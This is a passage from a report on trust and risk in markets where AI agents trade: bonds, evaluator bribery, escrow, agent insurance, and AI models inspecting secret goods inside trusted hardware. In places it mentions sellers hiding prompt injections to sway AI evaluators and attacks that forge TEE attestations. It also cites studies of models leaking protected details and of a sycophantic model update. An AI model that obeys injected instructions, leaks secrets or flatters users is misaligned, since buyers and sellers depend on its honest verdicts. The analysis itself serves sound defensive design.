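Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, recommend dividing a job until someone can verify the result of each part. This helps with software, where each part can have its own tests, but only if the tests are good. VCAP lets sellers suggest how to verify their own work, for example by searching a web page for certain words. The draft also allows the seller to skip automated verification. A marketplace would be unwise to offer that option to strangers.

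Checking that an airline has issued a ticket is also harder than it sounds. In the Agentic Settlement Protocol, the operator's software signs a receipt with the ticket number and stores a hash of it on the blockchain. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that this proves what the operator claimed and when, but not that the ticket exists. The buyer has a short period, such as 24 hours, to check with the airline and object.

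An evaluator could inspect a random 100 of the ten thousand wheat photographs. Suppose an honest seller mislabels 2% of photographs and a careless one 10%. If the evaluator rejected a dataset over a single wrong label in the sample, it would reject 87% of honest sellers' datasets. If it allowed up to five wrong labels, it would reject 1.5% of honest sellers' datasets and 94% of careless sellers'. The evaluator has to choose the sample after the seller has submitted the dataset's hash, so that the seller cannot correct only those 100 photographs.

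These figures are correct only if the evaluator can tell rust from septoria, and they don't include the evaluator's pay. If an expert needs five seconds per photograph and charges $30 an hour, inspecting the sample costs $4.17, slightly more than the $4 the buyer stood to gain from the trade. An AI model would be cheaper, but it might make more mistakes, and the seller could hide a prompt injection in the files.

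Sampling does not help when quality is a matter of taste. The Agentic Settlement Protocol keeps the money in escrow until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules on it, but a buyer who rejects a logo may sincerely dislike it or may be trying to get it for free. Tomašev and colleagues suggest rounds of feedback with a human for such work. Paying for each draft separately would limit what either side could lose in one round.

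### Bribes and false evaluators

An evaluator that can judge the work may still have a reason to lie. A seller with a worthless dataset receives $6 if the evaluator approves it, so it could offer a bribe of almost $6. A buyer that has received a good dataset could offer as much for a rejection. If the evaluator earns 30 cents per verdict, either bribe could be nearly twenty times its fee.

The seller may secretly own the evaluator, which is also a risk with ERC-8004's planned validators. Crapis and colleagues suggest using ERC-8004 ratings to choose evaluators for valuable jobs, but Xiong and colleagues showed that such ratings cost almost nothing to fake.

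One defence is to require evaluators to deposit a stake and to assign them to jobs at random. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion described a system like this, where new evaluators face a waiting period and those with larger stakes are more likely to be selected. Creating many identities does not help a cheat, because splitting a stake among them leaves the cheat's total chance of being selected unchanged.

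To deter bribery, an evaluator's expected loss of stake has to exceed the bribe. If a corrupt verdict has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, a $6 bribe calls for a stake of more than $60. One stake may also have to cover many verdicts. An evaluator with $60 at stake and 1,000 open jobs could accept a $6 bribe on each, collecting $6,000 at once, and then disappear. Someone also has to decide whether a verdict was corrupt, which requires a second evaluator that the parties trust more than the first.

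A panel is harder to corrupt than a single evaluator. If corrupt evaluators make up 20% of the pool and each job goes to one evaluator at random, they control 20% of verdicts. With panels of three and majority voting, they control about 10%, but three evaluators cost three times as much. The calculation assumes that honest members make mistakes independently. Three copies of the same AI model may all miss the same wrong label or follow the same hidden instruction. Tomašev and colleagues warn about overdependence on a few models.

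They also describe paying evaluators who vote with the majority. This rewards accuracy if evaluators expect each other to try to judge the work correctly. But if most evaluators approve work without reading it, the safest vote is to approve.

Tomašev and colleagues propose using a panel only after a complaint, to avoid paying for an evaluation of every job. The seller deposits a bond before starting. The contract treats the work as good unless the buyer objects within a set period and deposits a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract then releases or confiscates the deposits.

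The matching bond discourages false complaints, but it can discourage honest ones too. Suppose the loser forfeits its bond and a successful buyer gets its $6 back. A complaint is then worthwhile if the buyer's chance of winning is above 50% with a $6 bond, or above 77% with a $20 bond. A buyer with a good case might give up if the panel is unpredictable.

The length of the challenge period also matters, because wrong labels may be discovered late. For errors found after the period ends, Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering the seller's reputation, which is a weak penalty where sellers can easily create new identities.

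The seller may have hired another agent to write the labels. Tomašev and colleagues hold the seller responsible to the buyer for that agent's mistakes, and the seller then has to recover the loss under its own agreement with that agent. The seller would be wise to delay paying the agent until the buyer can no longer object.

### How large should a bond be?

None of these designs includes a formula for the bond. This illustrative calculation extends the wheat example with made-up numbers and assumes that an evaluator judges every order. The price P is $6, an honest seller's cost C is $4, and the seller deposits a bond B, which it loses if the evaluator rejects its work. The evaluator rejects a fake with probability q and wrongly rejects honest work with probability e.

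An honest seller always pays C, receives P when the evaluator approves and loses B when it does not. A cheat sends an empty file that costs nothing. Their average profits are:

honest seller: (1 − e)P − eB − C

cheat: (1 − q)P − qB

Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if

(q − e)(P + B) ≥ C.

An honest seller also has to avoid a loss, or it will stop selling, so

(1 − e)P − eB ≥ C.

If the evaluator wrongly rejects one honest delivery in ten, the results are:

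| Bond | Share of fakes the evaluator must catch | Honest seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | $1.40 |
| $6 | 43% | $0.80 |
| $14 | 30% | $0 |
| $20 | 25% | −$0.60 |

A $6 bond works well if the evaluator catches at least 43% of fakes. A $20 bond deters cheats even with a weaker evaluator, but it drives away honest sellers unless the price rises to about $6.67.

A larger bond can therefore make up for a poor evaluator only to a limited extent. Combining the two conditions shows that no bond works unless

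q/e ≥ P/(P − C).

At these prices, the evaluator must be at least three times as likely to reject fake work as honest work. If the seller's cost were $5.40, the minimum would be ten times. An evaluator that decides by coin toss is useless, however much the seller deposits.

If a confiscated bond goes to the buyer, a wrongful rejection of the wheat dataset is worth $12 to a dishonest buyer instead of $6, so the buyer can offer the evaluator a larger bribe. Destroying the bond or giving it to an unconnected party would avoid this, but a cheated buyer would then recover only the price.

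### What a hold costs

Bonds and held payments tie up money. A seller with 1,000 open orders and a $6 bond on each has $6,000 tied up. If it borrows that sum at 10% a year and each hold lasts ten days, the interest is less than two cents per order. Finding a lender may be harder than paying the interest, especially for a new agent with no history and no other collateral.

Each step on a blockchain also has a network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the x402 payments they counted on Base cost a total of about $356,000 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each. An ERC-8183 job needs about five steps: creating it, setting the price, paying in, submitting the work and approving it. If each step cost as much as an x402 payment, the fees would total about 1.3 cents. That is negligible for a $6 order but a third of the price of a 4-cent one, and it excludes any payment to the evaluator. Tomašev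 and colleagues accept that such protections are not worthwhile for small, routine tasks.

x402 has a cheaper option for repeated small purchases. The buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller cashes many vouchers in a single transaction. The buyer can stop signing after one bad answer, but its agent has to notice it. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that the spending controls in the internet company Cloudflare's planned wallets apply to single payments and not to sequences of them. They would not stop an agent from repeating a 4-cent mistake thousands of times.

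Errors in the contract's code can cost users more than the fees do. ERC-8183 requires the buyer to state the expected price when it pays, so that the seller cannot raise it beforehand, but the sample code omits this check. A seller could change the price from $6 to $60 just before the buyer's payment, and the contract would take $60 if the buyer had given it permission to withdraw that much. The sample code also lets an administrator replace the program, or raise the platform's fee on jobs already under way to the whole payment. Anyone who used the code unchanged would have to trust that administrator, much as traders on Evolution had to trust its owners.

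According to Shopify, nobody can change the code of the Commerce Payments Protocol, so no administrator can steal its funds in this way, but nobody can fix a mistake in it either. To limit the damage from an undiscovered flaw, the contract keeps the money of each operator's customers separate, and operators can switch new payments to a corrected version.

Complying with the law on holding other people's money adds a further cost, of unclear size. Mohammadkhani and colleagues call their escrow "non-custodial" because the operator cannot send the money wherever it likes, but they concede that the operator decides when to capture the payment. They also propose a version, which they describe as custodial, that pays trusted sellers immediately and funds refunds from a reserve the operator controls. They leave open how regulators would classify this reserve and which stablecoin rules would apply.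 An operator might need a licence in some places, as independent escrow companies do in California.

Even a hold that works perfectly protects only the money inside it. Crapis and colleagues describe a hook for a buyer that hires an agent to exchange one currency for another. If the fee is $5 and the buyer is exchanging $1,000, the contract holds the $5 while the hook sends the $1,000 directly to the seller. If the seller disappears, the buyer recovers the $5 fee but not the $1,000.

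## The Agentic Risk Standard: insuring what escrow cannot protect

Escrow can hold the fee of an agent that exchanges currency, trades shares or moves savings between accounts, but not the money the agent handles. This money is called entrusted funds, meaning money that an agent must control before anyone can check its work.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes insuring entrusted funds that escrow cannot protect. Its Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), released in April 2026, is an open set of rules for when each party's money moves. ARS keeps the fee in escrow and lets the customer insure the entrusted funds with an underwriter, which takes on a stated risk of loss in return for a premium. ARS can rely on AP2 to show that the customer authorised the job and on x402 to move the money, but neither compensates the customer if the job fails.

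Two of the seven authors work for T54, the startup that publishes the standard's code, and one works for Virtuals, which runs the Agent Commerce Protocol. Both companies stand to gain if agents adopt ARS.

### Who has to approve

Each job starts with a signed agreement that fixes the task, the fee, the deadlines, the test of success and whether the agent will need the customer's funds. Every later message includes a hash of this agreement, so neither side can substitute other terms. If the agent just has to write a report, the fee is the only money at risk, so escrow is enough.

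If the agent needs entrusted funds, it asks an underwriter to cover the job. The underwriter may refuse. If it agrees, it sets a premium for the customer and may require the agent to deposit a bond. The funds then need approval before they move.

| Who ordered the job | Whose approval releases the funds |
|---|---|
| A person | The person or the underwriter |
| An assistant, which is itself an agent | The assistant, plus either the person or the underwriter |

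The second rule stops a hijacked assistant from sending the money on its own. The person still has to act at least once in nearly every job, because ARS lets only a human pay the premium. If the underwriter refuses, or the agent will not deposit the bond, the job can go ahead only after a human signs a statement accepting the whole risk. Requiring a human is sensible when $10,000 is at stake, but it would be a nuisance for someone whose assistant makes a hundred small exchanges a day.

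Under ARS, the customer pays the premium before the agent decides whether to deposit the bond. If the agent refuses and the customer goes ahead anyway, the job has no cover, but ARS provides refunds only for cancelled jobs. The signed agreement would have to specify who keeps the premium.

### Converting $10

Hua and colleagues illustrate the rules with a customer called Andy, whose assistant wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars by a deadline. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, but the exchange agent asks for $2. The assistant agrees and locks the fee in escrow. The underwriter asks for a $0.20 premium and a $1 bond. The exchange agent receives the $10 once it has deposited the bond, Andy has paid, and the approvals have been given. It then exchanges the money through a bank and submits the receipt, which an evaluator compares with the agreement.

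| | The exchange succeeds | The whole $10 is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Has his Canadian dollars and has paid $2.20 | Gets back the $10 and the $2 fee, but not the $0.20 |
| Exchange agent | Earns $2 and gets its bond back | Earns nothing and loses the $1 bond |
| Underwriter | Keeps the $0.20 | Adds $9 to the bond to repay Andy, and ends $8.80 down |

The right-hand column assumes that the policy covers the full $10, that the bond goes towards compensating Andy and that the premium is not refundable. An exchange agent that stole the $10 would still be $9 ahead after losing its bond. The underwriter would then have to find whoever ran the agent, which may be as hard as it would have been for Andy.

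If the exchange fails with probability p, the underwriter pays out $9p on average. It breaks even when

9p = 0.20, so p ≈ 2.2%,

or one failure in 45 jobs. If it could not collect the bond, the break-even rate would be 2%. If it needed half the premium for running costs, the rate would be 1.1%. A failure that lost only half of Andy's money would cost it $4 instead of $9, and it could then afford one failure in 20.

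### A simulated market

Hua and colleagues tested the underwriting rules in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The median job involved about $55, the average chance of failure was 15%, and customers without cover lost the full amount when a job failed. At a 15% failure rate, the break-even premium for Andy's exchange would be $1.35 instead of $0.20.

The simulated underwriter set its premium as

premium = p̂ × (M − D) × (1 + λ).

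M is the amount entrusted, D is the bond, p̂ is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, and λ is a surcharge for costs and profit. The bond rose from a small share of M for safe jobs to nearly all of it for risky ones. Customers bought cover if they expected to lose more than the premium. The chance that an agent would deposit the bond fell from 90% when the bond was negligible to 10% when it equaled M. When an agent refused, half of the customers went ahead without cover.

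With no surcharge, customers chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than in a market without underwriting. With a 100% surcharge, they chose cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 24% lower. Failures also fell by 12% to 23%, because the bond requirement stopped some risky jobs from going ahead.

The underwriter lost $1,412 with no surcharge and made a profit at every surcharge from 10% upwards, peaking at $9,431 at 60%. Hua and colleagues conclude that it needs a surcharge to survive. This is surely right for a real company with costs to pay, but the $1,412 loss is weak evidence for it. In this test the underwriter knew the true risk of every job and, with no surcharge, charged exactly what it expected to pay out. Its expected profit was therefore zero, and the loss may have been bad luck.

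Errors in estimating risk mattered more. When the underwriter missed all of the risk, the formula set the premium at zero. Customers then took cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483 overall. Underpricing can therefore make an underwriter popular while driving it towards failure. Overestimating risk protected the underwriter's balance but required larger bonds, which drive agents away. Customers' losses fell by between 16% and 44%, depending on the bond schedule.

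The figures for customers' losses leave out the premiums customers paid. Suppose a $100 job has a 15% chance of failure and requires a $50 bond, as it would under one of the schedules tested. Without cover, the customer loses $15 on average. With a 100% surcharge, the premium is also $15 (0.15 × 50 × 2), so the customer has swapped a 15% chance of losing $100 for a certain loss of $15. Some people would accept that trade, but the simulation would count the loss as eliminated.

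The simulation does not measure agents' profits either. The agent in this example would forfeit $7.50 per job on average, and its fee would have to cover that loss. The simulation used assumed values for the failure rates and everyone's willingness to pay. It also assumed that the evaluator never made a mistake and that jobs failed independently.

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Hua describing protection under ARS as "deterministic, not probabilistic". The rule for paying a claim is deterministic, but the payment depends on whether the underwriter has the money. ARS lets underwriters lock up a reserve for claims but does not require it. If capital costs 10% a year, reserving $9 for Andy's exchange would cost a quarter of a cent for a day. If an agent managed his $10 for a month, the reserve would cost 7.5 cents, more than a third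 of the premium.

### What insurers sell in 2026

Most existing business insurance policies were written without agents in mind. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy might cover a data breach involving AI, and an errors-and-omissions policy might cover harm caused by faulty software, even if neither mentions AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops a certification standard for insuring agents, a conflict of interest that the report discloses.

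Insurers are removing some of this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which includes any trained system able to create "content or responses" and so probably applies to most agents. The main exclusion is for general liability policies, which pay for harms such as injury and property damage. If an agent lost a customer's money, the claim would more likely fall under an errors-and-omissions policy.

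W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers account for over 60% of the filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28%. An insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it in every policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

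Other insurers sell explicit cover for AI. AgentInsured (2026), a vendor's website, sorted the main ones by customer in April 2026.

| Customer | Insurers or products |
|---|---|
| Small businesses | HSB |
| Startups and growing technology companies | Vouch, Corgi |
| Mid-sized companies | Counterpart, Testudo |
| Large companies | Armilla, Munich Re's aiSure, programmes at Lloyd's of London |

Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million and describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

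Some insurers want an agent to be certified before they cover it. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs obtained a policy for its agents based on AIUC-1, AIUC's standard. AgentInsured describes an audit with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and a review of how the company handles data and responds to incidents. To stay certified, an agent must also meet set scores in quarterly tests. Klaimee, a startup, advertises a much faster process on its launch page, with a risk evaluation, a certificate and liability insurance all in under 24 hours.

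These policies mainly insure companies that build or use agents. If Andy lost $10 to an agent whose owner had liability insurance, he would first have to show that the owner was legally responsible. Under ARS, he would claim on cover he had bought himself and need to show only that an agreed type of failure had occurred.

### Pricing without past claims

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that there is no history of settled claims for AI agents. They suggest pricing each job by its customer, its task and the agent's recorded actions. In their simulated portfolio, a single price for everyone who used the same product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the detailed price missed it by $569.

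The single price also drove away customers with low-risk jobs, who overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job. As they left, the price rose for the riskier customers who stayed. But the simulated losses came from rules the researchers had written, so the $569 does not show how well the method would predict real claims. Xu and colleagues also conclude that an insurer can price an agent's risk only if the agent has a defined role and limited permissions. An agent that only exchanges currency might qualify, but a general assistant with access to Andy's whole bank account would not.

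Tests can partly replace a record of past claims. To be 95% confident that Andy's exchange agent fails less than 2.2% of the time, an underwriter would need 134 consecutive test exchanges without a failure. That is affordable for small exchanges, but the underwriter would have to start again whenever the agent switched to a new model. Tests also can't rule out theft, because a thief could behave perfectly in every one.

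Trout and colleagues offer nuclear power as a more hopeful precedent. Early insurers had almost no accidents to learn from, yet their estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation was roughly right. But they had engineers who could inspect each plant, and a reactor's design does not change quickly.

### When many agents fail at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an underwriter covers 10,000 exchanges like Andy's every month and collects $2,000 in premiums. If 1% fail, it pays about $900 in claims, an amount that will vary little from month to month.

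Now suppose that all the exchange agents use the same AI model and that, in one month out of a hundred, a faulty update makes half of the exchanges fail. The underwriter then owes $45,000. The shortfall of $43,000 would wipe out more than three years of normal profits. Selling ten times as many policies would not help, because the shortfall would also be ten times as large. Xu and colleagues express this as a limit on what pooling can achieve. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

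q(1 − q)(S − N)²,

where q is the chance of the shared failure, S is the average loss per policy when it happens, and N is the average loss in normal times. Here q is 1%, S is $4.50 and N is $0.09. The standard deviation therefore never falls below about $0.44 per policy, more than twice the premium.

The assumption of a shared model is realistic, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A similar change that made agents too trusting of sellers could affect thousands of insured customers before anyone reversed it. Many developers keep a second company's model as a backup, which helps if the first model stops working but not if it keeps running and makes bad decisions.

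An underwriter can limit its exposure in several ways, but each has a drawback. It could cap its payments for any one cause at $10,000. In the bad month, each of the 5,000 customers would then receive $2 from the underwriter and $1 from the bond, so Andy would recover $3 of his $10. It could also exclude failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now, but Andy would then have no cover in the month when he was most likely to need it.

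Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, would protect Andy better. If a reinsurer paid everything above $10,000 a month, it would owe $35,000 in the bad month, or $350 a month on average. The underwriter could afford that out of its normal monthly profit of $1,100. But a reinsurer that covered many such underwriters could face claims from all of them at once, so it would need large reserves and would charge for them. In another simulation by Xu and colleagues, an extra charge for the worst losses raised the rate at which premiums covered claims and administrative costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

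For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout and colleagues suggest a fund in which AI companies insure one another, with governments covering the most extreme losses.

### Carelessness and fraud

Customers and agents may take less care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose a five-cent check would reduce the chance of losing Andy's $10 from 2% to 1%. Without insurance, the check saves him ten cents on average, so it is worth buying, but with full cover it saves him nothing. A deductible, the part of a loss the customer bears, would have to exceed $5 to give Andy a reason to pay for the check again, which would leave less than half his money insured.

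The exchange agent also has too little at stake. It would lose its $2 fee and $1 bond in a failure, so the check saves it only three cents. A bond of more than $3 would change that, but some agents would refuse to deposit that much. The underwriter has the most to gain, because the check saves it nine cents. It could pay for the check or make it a condition of cover.

This is the main argument for letting insurers set safety standards. AIUC made a similar case at its launch, saying that insurance would push AI vendors towards better practices (Fortune, 2025). Evidence from cyber insurance gives the argument some support. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured companies' losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Insurers may have made their customers more careful, or accepted only companies that were already careful.

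Fraud is harder to prevent. Andy could secretly own the exchange agent, send himself the $10 and report it stolen. He would pay a $0.20 premium, forfeit a $1 bond and collect $10, for a profit of $8.80. The approval rules would not stop him, because he controls both the assistant and the exchange agent, and the underwriter has already agreed to the job. A $10 bond would make the fraud unprofitable, but few agents could afford to post a bond as large as the sum each customer entrusts to them. An underwriter that accepted smaller bonds would need to know who controlled both agents, which is difficult when anyone can create an identity for almost nothing.

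### Arguing over a claim

The parties may also disagree about whether a loss counts as a failure. Andy's request includes an amount, an account and a deadline, but no minimum exchange rate. If the agent exchanged his $10 on time at a terrible rate, an evaluator might have to approve the work. A minimum rate in the agreement would solve this.

Trading is harder to insure because a sensible trade can still lose money. A policy that paid for every losing trade would let customers keep their winnings and pass their losses to the underwriter. A policy that covered only mistakes would have to define them in a way that an evaluator could apply. The evaluator could identify unauthorised trades fairly easily but would find poor judgement harder to identify.

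The companies involved may also blame one another. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, describes a business that blames an agent's developer, who replies that the business set the agent up wrongly. If a policy excludes failures of the underlying model, the model's provider becomes a third company that could be at fault. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require records of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, so that an investigator can rerun the same request on the model alone and see whether it makes the same error. Some models give different answers to the same request, so the rerun may be inconclusive.

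Insurance also increases the amount of money that depends on each verdict. With cover, a finding of failure is worth $12 to Andy instead of $2, so he could pay a larger bribe for it and still profit. The underwriter would lose $9 from the same verdict and may contest it even when Andy is right.

Investigating a $10 claim would cost more than paying it, so the underwriter would do better to pay quickly and refuse customers who claim too often. If the claim were for $10,000, both sides would want a proper hearing. Hua and colleagues do not say which failures software should settle, which need a human evaluator and which should go to court.

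## AI models as neutral inspectors of secret goods

An evaluator can check the wheat photographs before the payment is released from escrow. Some goods cannot be checked this way, because a buyer who has seen them no longer needs to buy them.

Suppose a laboratory has found a way to prepare wheat photographs that makes a classifier much better at telling rust from septoria. The method fits on one page. It is worth $100,000 to the seed company, while the laboratory could earn only $20,000 from it on its own. The company will not pay for a page it has not read, because the method might be useless. Once it has read the page, it can use the method without paying.

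The economist Kenneth Arrow described this disclosure problem in 1962, and ordinary escrow does not solve it. An escrow agent could hold the page and the money, but somebody at the company would still have to read the page before accepting it. If the company then refused, it would get its money back and keep what it had learned. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) illustrates the missing step with a spy who sells a list of names to the KGB. The KGB pays through an intermediary, checks the names, and can get its money back only after taking a pill that makes it forget them.

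Sellers can't safely show a secret to a buyer who will remember it, so buyers offer what an average secret is worth. Sellers of better secrets then withdraw, which lowers the average value, and buyers offer even less. The law gives some protection to a laboratory selling a secret method to a company, but a patent would publish the method, and under a confidentiality agreement the laboratory would have to discover and prove that the company was using the method inside private software.

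### A reader that forgets

Unlike a person, a program can be made to forget what it has read. The two sides could start a fresh copy of an AI model, have it read the page and give a verdict or a price, and then erase that copy with everything it had read. The laboratory would need to be sure that nobody had kept the page.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) offer a way to do this. A TEE is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory, which the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running there through an exchange called attestation. The laboratory sends the TEE a random number, and the chip returns a signed statement containing that number and a hash of the program. The signature shows that the chip is genuine, and the random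 number shows that the statement is new.

The hash identifies the program but does not show what it does, so someone the laboratory trusts still has to read the code and confirm that it deletes the page after a refusal.

### The bargain with and without a TEE

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) puts two AI agents, one for each side, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The company gives its agent a maximum budget. The laboratory's agent shows the company's agent the whole page, and the two agents bargain. If both accept a price, the program releases the page to the company and the money to the laboratory. If either refuses, the program deletes everything.

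In their model, the invention is worth ω to the buyer, and the seller could earn a fraction α₀ of that alone. A buyer who saw the invention outside a TEE would take it without paying, so the seller shows nothing. Inside the TEE, the agents choose the price P that maximises the product of their gains from the deal:

(P − α₀ω)(ω − P).

The best price lies halfway between the seller's outside earnings and the buyer's value, so

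P = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

For the laboratory's method, α₀ is 0.2, θ is 0.6 and the price is $60,000.

| | Laboratory gets | Seed company gets |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure and no sale | $20,000 | $0 |
| The company reads the page and does not pay | $0 | $100,000 |
| Inspection in a TEE, then a sale | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The middle row assumes that the method is worth nothing to the laboratory once copied. If the laboratory could still sell the method to other seed companies, it would have less to lose from disclosure.

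Real agents also misjudge value, so Stephenson and colleagues add a random error to the buyer's offer. If the offer is too low, the seller refuses and both lose the deal. If it is too high, the buyer overpays, but never by more than its budget allows. Suppose a method is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100,000, and the company caps its agent's budget at $60,000, the right price for the most valuable method. The company then gains on average as long as errors stay below $60,000 in either direction, compared with $40,000 without the cap.

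### An earlier market for information

Stephenson and colleagues assume that agents can judge what they read. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues had already tested whether inspection helps AI buyers choose in a simulated market (*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, 2024). The goods were passages from 725 research papers, and the buyers had 110 questions to answer on a budget. A buyer's agent could read the passages on offer, but the software erased any the agent did not buy.

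In one test, the agents chose among three passages, including the one that had inspired the question. Llama 2 bought only that passage about 18 percentage points more often when it could read the text than when it saw only titles. The increase was about 17 points for GPT-4 and about 5 for GPT-3.5. In the full market, agents that could inspect the text also gave better answers for the same spending, especially at higher amounts. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once an agent had spent about $50 in play money. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 comparisons it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

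When choosing what to buy, Llama 2 favoured the last passage on the list, and GPT-3.5 avoided the first. GPT-3.5 also tended to buy the same information twice in different words, unless it was instructed to stage a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who opposed overspending. These models are now old, but anyone choosing an inspector should still test whether the order of the offers changes its verdict.

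The sellers in this market had fixed prices and did not try to manipulate the buyers. The sellers also had to rely on the simulation's operator to erase unsold passages, a task a TEE could take over.

### Where cryptography costs too much

Two millionaires can already use cryptography to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. But someone must first write the calculation as a circuit of simple operations, and nobody knows how to do that for a question like "Is this method new to us?" Running a language model under encryption would avoid this problem, but Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes per token, roughly a word, with a fairly small model. Running a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead slows it by less than 7%.

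A seller could instead use cryptography to prove selected facts about its secret, but the buyer would have to know which facts to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and is then sent an elephant.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, the inputs it may receive and the answers it may give, and the model keeps nothing afterwards. Research groups could submit their projects and learn only whether they were competing. A regulator could ask whether a business stored customer data unsafely and receive only a yes or a no.

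The seed company could use the same arrangement to compare the laboratory's page with its own private notes and find out in advance whether it already knew the method.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that these guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, because they depend on how well the model behaves. In their test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, was right only 35% of the time when it checked whether a graph's colouring gave any two neighbouring nodes the same colour. It wrote correct code for the check more often. An inspector should likewise use ordinary software for anything it can measure, such as how much the laboratory's method improves accuracy on the company's test photographs, which would also stay secret.

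A sealed test of this kind suits data and software. It would be much less useful for a new seed coating, which might need a season in the field before anyone knew whether it worked.

### Tests in 2026

Agents do not always take advantage of a trusted execution environment (TEE). In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to answer a buyer's enquiry about an invention, in 2,000 runs covering ten inventions. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

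| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It was in a TEE, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It was in a TEE, and the attestation was valid | 0.468 |
| It was supposedly in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

A failed check made all ten models more guarded, but a successful check had mixed effects. Given a valid proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much as with no proof, while GPT-4o disclosed 71% less. On average, an unsupported claim of safety worked almost as well as a proof.

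Stephenson and colleagues' model predicts full disclosure in a secure TEE, so these scores look low. But Bottazzi and Park scored only one reply per run, and a sensible negotiator might hold something back at first. They also told the agents about a TEE but did not use one, partly because a real one would have hidden the replies they needed to score. The laboratory could avoid the problem by having ordinary software verify the attestation before its agent receives the page, then instructing the agent to disclose everything.

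Duddu and He built a working prototype with Intel and Nvidia hardware. They found that a TEE alone does not keep a model from revealing secrets in its answers. In response to hostile questions about protected details, such as names and places in a document, unprotected models revealed some in 49% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the task. Extra training, plus a second model that checked each answer and rewrote it if necessary, reduced this to between 0% and 4%. A typical answer took two or three seconds, the check added about nine, and a rewrite added another 29.

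These figures may be too favourable for inventions. The researchers marked the protected details in advance, but the valuable part of the laboratory's page is an idea that the model could express in many ways. They also used the same type of model to check the answers and to judge whether a paraphrase had leaked, so the checker and the judge could miss the same leak.

More realistic tests may come from ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a British research programme with nearly £50 million in funding. The programme funds work on secure coordination between agents, and ARIA expects to open an arena for testing them in early 2027.

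### Breaking the hardware

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, defeated the protections of current server TEEs with equipment that cost less than $1,000. With physical access to an Intel machine, they extracted the key used to sign its attestations and could then sign false ones. They also passed Nvidia's check while running a model without protection, and extracted secret keys from a protected program on an AMD machine. A dishonest operator could use such an attack to copy the laboratory's page while assuring the laboratory that the page was safe.

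Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their TEEs' protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, also acknowledges that TEEs do not protect against all such attacks. In practice, the two sides can address this by using a machine in a data centre that neither controls. Some TEE services are now adding checks on a machine's location, or accepting only processors known to be in secure places.

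The data centre's operator could still be a risk. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research that traced, from the host computer, how a protected program used memory. AMD replied that such techniques were already known and outside its stated protections, and it recommended more careful programming.

Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting a secret among five TEE providers so that any three could reconstruct it but no two could. They estimate that this could protect a secret worth about $1 billion if three colluding providers had a 4.4% chance of being caught and each would then lose $7.5 billion. They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc. Even a single large cloud company would have far more to lose than to gain by stealing a method worth $100,000, but an anonymous operator might have nothing to lose.

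### Swaying the inspector

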